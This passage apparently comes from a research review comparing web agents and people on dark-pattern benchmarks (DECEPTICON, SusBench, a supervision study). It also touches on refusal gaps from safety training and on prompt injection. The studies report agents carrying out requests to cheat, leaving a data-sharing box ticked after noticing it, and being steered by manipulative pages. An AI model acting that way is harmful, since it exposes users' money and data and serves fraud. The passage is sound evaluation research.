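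The other explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. Pretraining exposes a model to an enormous range of text, while the examples that teach refusal come from a much narrower range. The model may therefore understand a kind of request that it never learnt to refuse. This explanation follows from the RLHF objective, which gives no weight to prompts outside the training data.

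The two accounts predict different results from further training. If the problem is coverage, adding examples of the missing kind should restore refusals of those requests without much effect on others. If the aims conflict, more examples may only make the assistant refuse more requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless. Measuring both kinds of refusal would help to tell the two accounts apart, just as paired questions distinguish better judgement from general caution.

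Failures on SaliTrap divide in a similar way. Some answers mention the problem but supply the plan anyway, so the model has the relevant fact but seems to put helpfulness first. Others never mention the problem, perhaps because the model had too little training on requests of that kind. GLM-5.1's results suggest that the same model can fail in both ways. Training that fixes one kind of failure may not fix the other.

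## Deceptive web pages and improper instructions

A user can ignore an assistant's bad advice, but an agent may buy the wrong thing or share personal data before anyone notices. In three studies, people and agents attempted the same tasks on web pages with dark patterns.

### One purchase and six kinds of dark pattern

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) sorts dark patterns into six kinds and uses the example of a user who asks for a bouquet costing less than $30. The table shows how each kind might look in an online flower shop.

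| Kind | What the shopper might see |
|---|---|
| Sneaking | The basket already contains a vase or premium delivery |
| Urgency | A timer claims that the offer ends in five minutes |
| Misdirection | The button for declining a greeting card reads "No, I don't care about my friends" |
| Social proof | A notice claims that 200 people have just bought the most expensive bouquet |
| Obstruction | The shop hides its prices, which makes bouquets hard to compare |
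| Forced action | The page seems to require an account, although a small link lets guests pay |

Cuvin and colleagues require that the user can complete the errand while avoiding the trick. A user who only says "buy a bouquet of flowers" hasn't ruled out a vase, but almost certainly doesn't want to pay for one. This is a hidden constraint, like the need to have the car at the car wash.

### DECEPTICON

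Cuvin and colleagues built 600 tasks on artificial websites and saved copies of 100 real pages that contained dark patterns. Each artificial task has a control version without the dark pattern. They gave the tasks to six agents and to 200 people recruited through Prolific, who received the same instructions and no warning about dark patterns.

An attempt counts as steered if the person or agent takes the action the trick promotes, even if they also complete the errand. The table shows how often this happened.

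| | Steered, artificial pages | Steered, real pages | Errand completed, artificial pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 20.8% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 81.0% |

On the control pages, every agent completed at least 98.7 per cent of the errands, and people completed all of them. The tricks therefore lowered GPT-5's completion rate by 74 percentage points, compared with 19 for people. This meets the first condition for a robustness gap, which is that a misleading cue reduces models' performance more than people's.

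The difference varied between kinds of trick on the artificial pages.

| Kind | People steered | Agents steered, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Obstruction | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Forced action | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Social proof | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |

Sneaking was the only kind of task on which an agent did better than people, and o3's 4.5-point lead could easily be chance. The paper reports a standard error of 2.0 points for the human figure, but that fits a sample of 600, the number of human attempts across all six kinds. With about 100 attempts at sneaking tasks, the error would be about five points, roughly the same as o3's.

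Adversarial selection probably doesn't explain the agents' poor results. A model wrote the tricks, and the researchers removed almost 70 per cent of the 1,990 candidates because they were faulty, impossible to complete or too similar to others. They designed a loop that used an agent's attempts to make each trick harder, but ran it only once to avoid fitting the tricks to that agent.

The description of the human test has some inconsistencies. In the earlier preprint, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) write that several people completed each task, but 600 attempts at 600 artificial tasks average only one per task. In the conference version, they state in the ethics statement that the study involved no human subjects, but elsewhere describe 200 participants. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference of 29 to 48 points, especially since a similar difference appeared on the real pages, where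 people made 1,000 attempts.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues also tested four sizes of the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL, and varied how much two other models could reason before acting.

| Model | Setting | Steered | Errand completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion parameters | 43.8% | 11.7% |
| | 7 billion | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| | 32 billion | 72.6% | 23.2% |
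| | 72 billion | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 tokens of reasoning | 38.5% | 16.4% |
| | 2,048 tokens | 57.7% | 38.5% |
| | 16,384 tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% |
| o3 | Low effort | 67.2% | 41.8% |
| | Medium effort | 68.0% | 38.5% |
| | High effort | 70.2% | 40.4% |

Researchers have concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. However, an agent can also avoid a trick because it can't use the website. When GLM-4.5V received only the positions of the clickable elements, dark patterns steered it in 6.7 per cent of attempts, but it failed to complete the task in 93.3 per cent.

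The smallest Qwen model had a similar problem. In at least 44 per cent of its attempts, it avoided the trick but did not complete the errand. Dark patterns steered it 3.7 times for every errand it completed, compared with 1.9 times for the largest model. Larger models were steered more often per attempt, probably in part because they were better at reaching the trick.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are harder to explain this way. Between the middle and highest reasoning limits, the steering rate rose by 13.5 points while the completion rate fell by 11.6. The rise for o3 is small enough to be due to chance.

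One of Gemini's tasks shows how extra reasoning can backfire. The user asked for the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone. With a low reasoning limit, Gemini dismissed the message as "classic marketing" and later chose another product. With the highest limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the message as a sign that the product might be worthwhile and bought it. The request didn't define "best", which gave the model a reason to look for clues.

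Warnings helped agents resist dark patterns, but even with accurate warnings, agents were steered more often than people. A general description of dark patterns lowered the average steering rate of four agents from 74.7 to 62.7 per cent, and a warning about the specific kind of trick on the page lowered it to 46.1 per cent. Cuvin and colleagues supplied the right specific warning every time, as a perfect detector would. GPT-5 had the lowest rate with these warnings, at 39.4 per cent, compared with 31.0 per cent for people who had no warning.

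When Cuvin and colleagues asked the same four models to look for dark patterns, the models found them in 63 to 73 per cent of the tasks that contained them. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the models don't act on information they have, as also happens with hidden constraints. The researchers report the effect of warnings only on pages with tricks, so it isn't clear whether a warned agent would also reject things the user wanted.

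### SusBench

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found almost no overall difference between people and agents. They created 313 tasks on 55 live commercial websites, including Amazon, Starbucks and UPS. A browser extension added a dark pattern, such as a preselected subscription, to the page as it loaded.

The 29 participants did the tasks in person at a university. Their median age was 25, and all of them shopped online at least once a week. Guo and colleagues told them they were taking part in a simulated shopping experiment and asked them to shop naturally. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 said they believed the dark patterns came from the websites themselves.

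People avoided the trick in 67.5 per cent of attempts, and the five agents avoided it in 62.4 to 68.3 per cent. The best agent was GPT-5 running in Browser Use, a program that lets a language model control a web browser. The statistical errors reported for each kind of trick imply about 300 human attempts, so the overall human figure has a sampling error of about five points either way. A small difference between people and agents could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the one in DECEPTICON.

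The next table gives the share of attempts in which the trick worked, so that the figures are comparable with DECEPTICON's.

| Kind | What it does | People steered | Agents steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Hides a fee behind a line of text | 82.4% | 85.3–91.7% |
| Preselection | Selects a paid option in advance | 55.9% | 63.3–86.7% |
| Trick wording | Uses double negatives | 53.3% | 47.7–65.9% |
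| Disguised advertisement | Makes an advertisement look like a normal button | 40.0% | 16.1–54.8% |
| Shaming | Makes refusal sound selfish or foolish | 14.7% | 2.9–17.1% |
| Pop-up advertisement | Interrupts with an offer | 13.8% | 0–34.5% |
| Fake social proof | Claims that an offer is popular | 9.1% | 6.1–7.4% |
| Forced action | Makes an optional step look necessary | 8.3% | 8.3–17.1% |
| False hierarchy | Makes the seller's preferred button stand out | 0% | 0–4.8% |

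All five agents did worse than people on preselection and hidden information, but people made only about 34 attempts at each, and no individual agent's difference from people was statistically significant. The scoring of hidden information is also strict, because anyone who never opens the line of text about an extra fee fails, even though missing the line isn't the same as agreeing to pay.

Some differences between agents came from how they received the page. Two saw only a screenshot, as a person does, and often failed to close pop-ups with a faint close button. Browser Use also supplied information from the page's code, which a person doesn't see, and drew a box around the button, which made it easier to find. But on some disguised advertisements, the box left out the small word "Advertisement" above the button, and the Browser Use agents running Gemini and Claude did much worse on this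 kind of trick than the screenshot-only agents.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Dark patterns steered people about equally often in the two studies, in 31.0 per cent of attempts on DECEPTICON's artificial pages and 32.5 per cent in SusBench. But models that appear in both studies were steered about twice as often in DECEPTICON.

| | DECEPTICON, artificial pages | SusBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
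| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% and 37.6%, in two programs |
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |

The choice of models therefore can't explain the disagreement. The choice of participants probably doesn't explain it either, although DECEPTICON's paid online workers might have performed differently on SusBench's pages.

The programs controlling the browser may explain part of the difference. SusBench ran GPT-5 and Gemini in Browser Use, while DECEPTICON ran them in a simpler program. But DECEPTICON ran o3 in Browser Use, and dark patterns still steered it in 59.6 per cent of attempts.

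The scoring rules also differ, though not by enough to explain the difference in results. SusBench excludes attempts in which the person or agent never responded to the trick, which made up 8.3 per cent of GPT-5's attempts. Even if the trick had worked in all of them, GPT-5's rate would rise only from 31.7 to about 37 per cent.

The mix of tricks matters more. Agents did worst in DECEPTICON on social proof and obstruction, which make up 190 of the 600 artificial tasks, and SusBench has no separate category for obstruction. Without those two kinds, GPT-5's rate in DECEPTICON would be about 61 per cent and the human rate about 32 per cent, which would shrink the difference between them from 40 to 29 points.

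Tricks with the same name may also work differently in the two studies. The studies found roughly similar results for items and options added in advance, which steered people slightly more than half the time and most agents more often than that. Their results differ most on social proof, which steered agents in 60.0 to 94.1 per cent of attempts in DECEPTICON but in at most 7.4 per cent in SusBench.

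In SusBench's example of social proof, a free trial comes with a message about other customers, and the agent can avoid the trick by clicking "No, thanks". In DECEPTICON, the popularity message can be about the products the agent has to choose between, and it may seem like useful evidence. An agent that is good at declining unnecessary offers could do well on SusBench and still let a false claim influence which product it buys.

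This explanation fits the air fryer example, but neither study tested it. Researchers could test it by putting the same popularity notice on an optional extra in one version of a page and on one of several suitable products in another. If the notice changed agents' choices much more often in the second version, the type of choice would explain much of the disagreement.

How the tricks were made is another possible cause. DECEPTICON's designers had a model write code to steer the user towards a specified failure, while the SusBench team checked and revised every trick to make it look realistic on its host site. But artificial websites can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did much worse than people on DECEPTICON's saved copies of real pages.

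In the two benchmarks, agents and people both often overlook preselected extras, and agents do much worse than people on some designs, but the results don't support a single figure for how much worse agents are than people. Neither study trained an agent on some dark patterns and tested it on others, so they provide no evidence on whether new tricks keep working after developers fix old ones, which is the second condition for a robustness gap.

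### People who watch an agent work

If people notice some tricks that agents miss, supervision might help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern, using one artificial website for each pattern. Then 22 people did eight of the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, which had done best in the first test, on the other eight.

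Participants watched a recording of Operator doing the task, rather than supervising it live, and could pause the video. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The table shows the largest changes and the two tasks on which people did worse with the agent.

| Kind | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
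| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| An unwanted item in the basket | 70.0% | 100% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Social proof | 100% | 90.9% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Average avoidance across all 16 tasks rose from 72.0 to 84.5 per cent. Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but they count four in which nothing changed. Supervision helped in ten and made results worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's answer could change a result by about nine percentage points.

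Some of the improvement probably came from Operator. In the first test, it avoided 11 of the tricks without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a participant could avoid those 11 by letting the video run. On the five tasks where Operator had asked for a decision, participants avoided the tricks an average of 33 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 54 per cent when they supervised.

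Supervisors also avoided some tricks by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected. This prevents an unwanted purchase, but the user doesn't get what they asked for. Supervision narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulative messages about other products. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of tasks they did alone.

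People and agents also made mistakes for different reasons. Participants often skimmed pages and relied on habit. For example, some created an account because other websites had required one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned a pre-ticked box that let the website share the user's information, but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed a duplicate item in the basket and went to the checkout anyway, while 70 per cent of the people working alone on that task corrected the basket.

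An agent could also avoid a trick without recognising it. GPT-4o ignored emotionally manipulative text because it chose the first item at a reasonable price. The same habit could lead to the wrong purchase on a page that listed the seller's promoted item first. Tang and colleagues note that an agent's written reasons may not reflect what determined its action, and they asked Operator for its reasons only after the task. The written reasons are therefore weaker evidence than the purchases and ticked boxes.

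The agents in these three studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how newer agents would compare with people on the same pages.

### When the instruction itself is improper

In all these tests, the user makes a legitimate request and the web page is deceptive. In other cases, the request itself is improper, as when a user tells an agent to report a false result for money. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Köbis and colleagues compared people and language models told to cheat on someone else's behalf. The models were far more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat fully.

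Obeying such an instruction is different from being fooled by a web page. Suppose an agent submits an expenses claim for a taxi ride that never happened. If the form added the ride by default and the agent overlooked it, closer attention to the page would have prevented the mistake, and pointing out the error should be enough to make the agent remove the ride. If the user asked for the false claim, closer attention would not have helped, and pointing out that the ride never happened would give the agent no new information.

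The human baseline also means something different for improper instructions than for deceptive pages. On a deceptive page, people and agents are both trying to do what the user wants, and the test measures how often the page stops them. People asked to cheat may refuse because they think it is wrong or fear being caught. A model's higher rate of obedience therefore shows that it is more willing to follow such requests, but doesn't show that irrelevant cues mislead it more easily.

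The agents that noticed the ticked box and left it ticked fall between these cases. They had the relevant information, and nobody had asked them to share the user's data. They behaved more like the models that identified an impossible request and still supplied the plan.

In prompt injection, the improper instruction comes from the web page. The agent may understand the text but treat it as coming from someone with the authority to give orders. Cuvin and colleagues describe earlier attacks of this kind as designed specifically for agents. All three studies showed people and agents the same dark patterns, but none compared the two groups on pages with planted instructions, so they provide no human baseline for those attacks.
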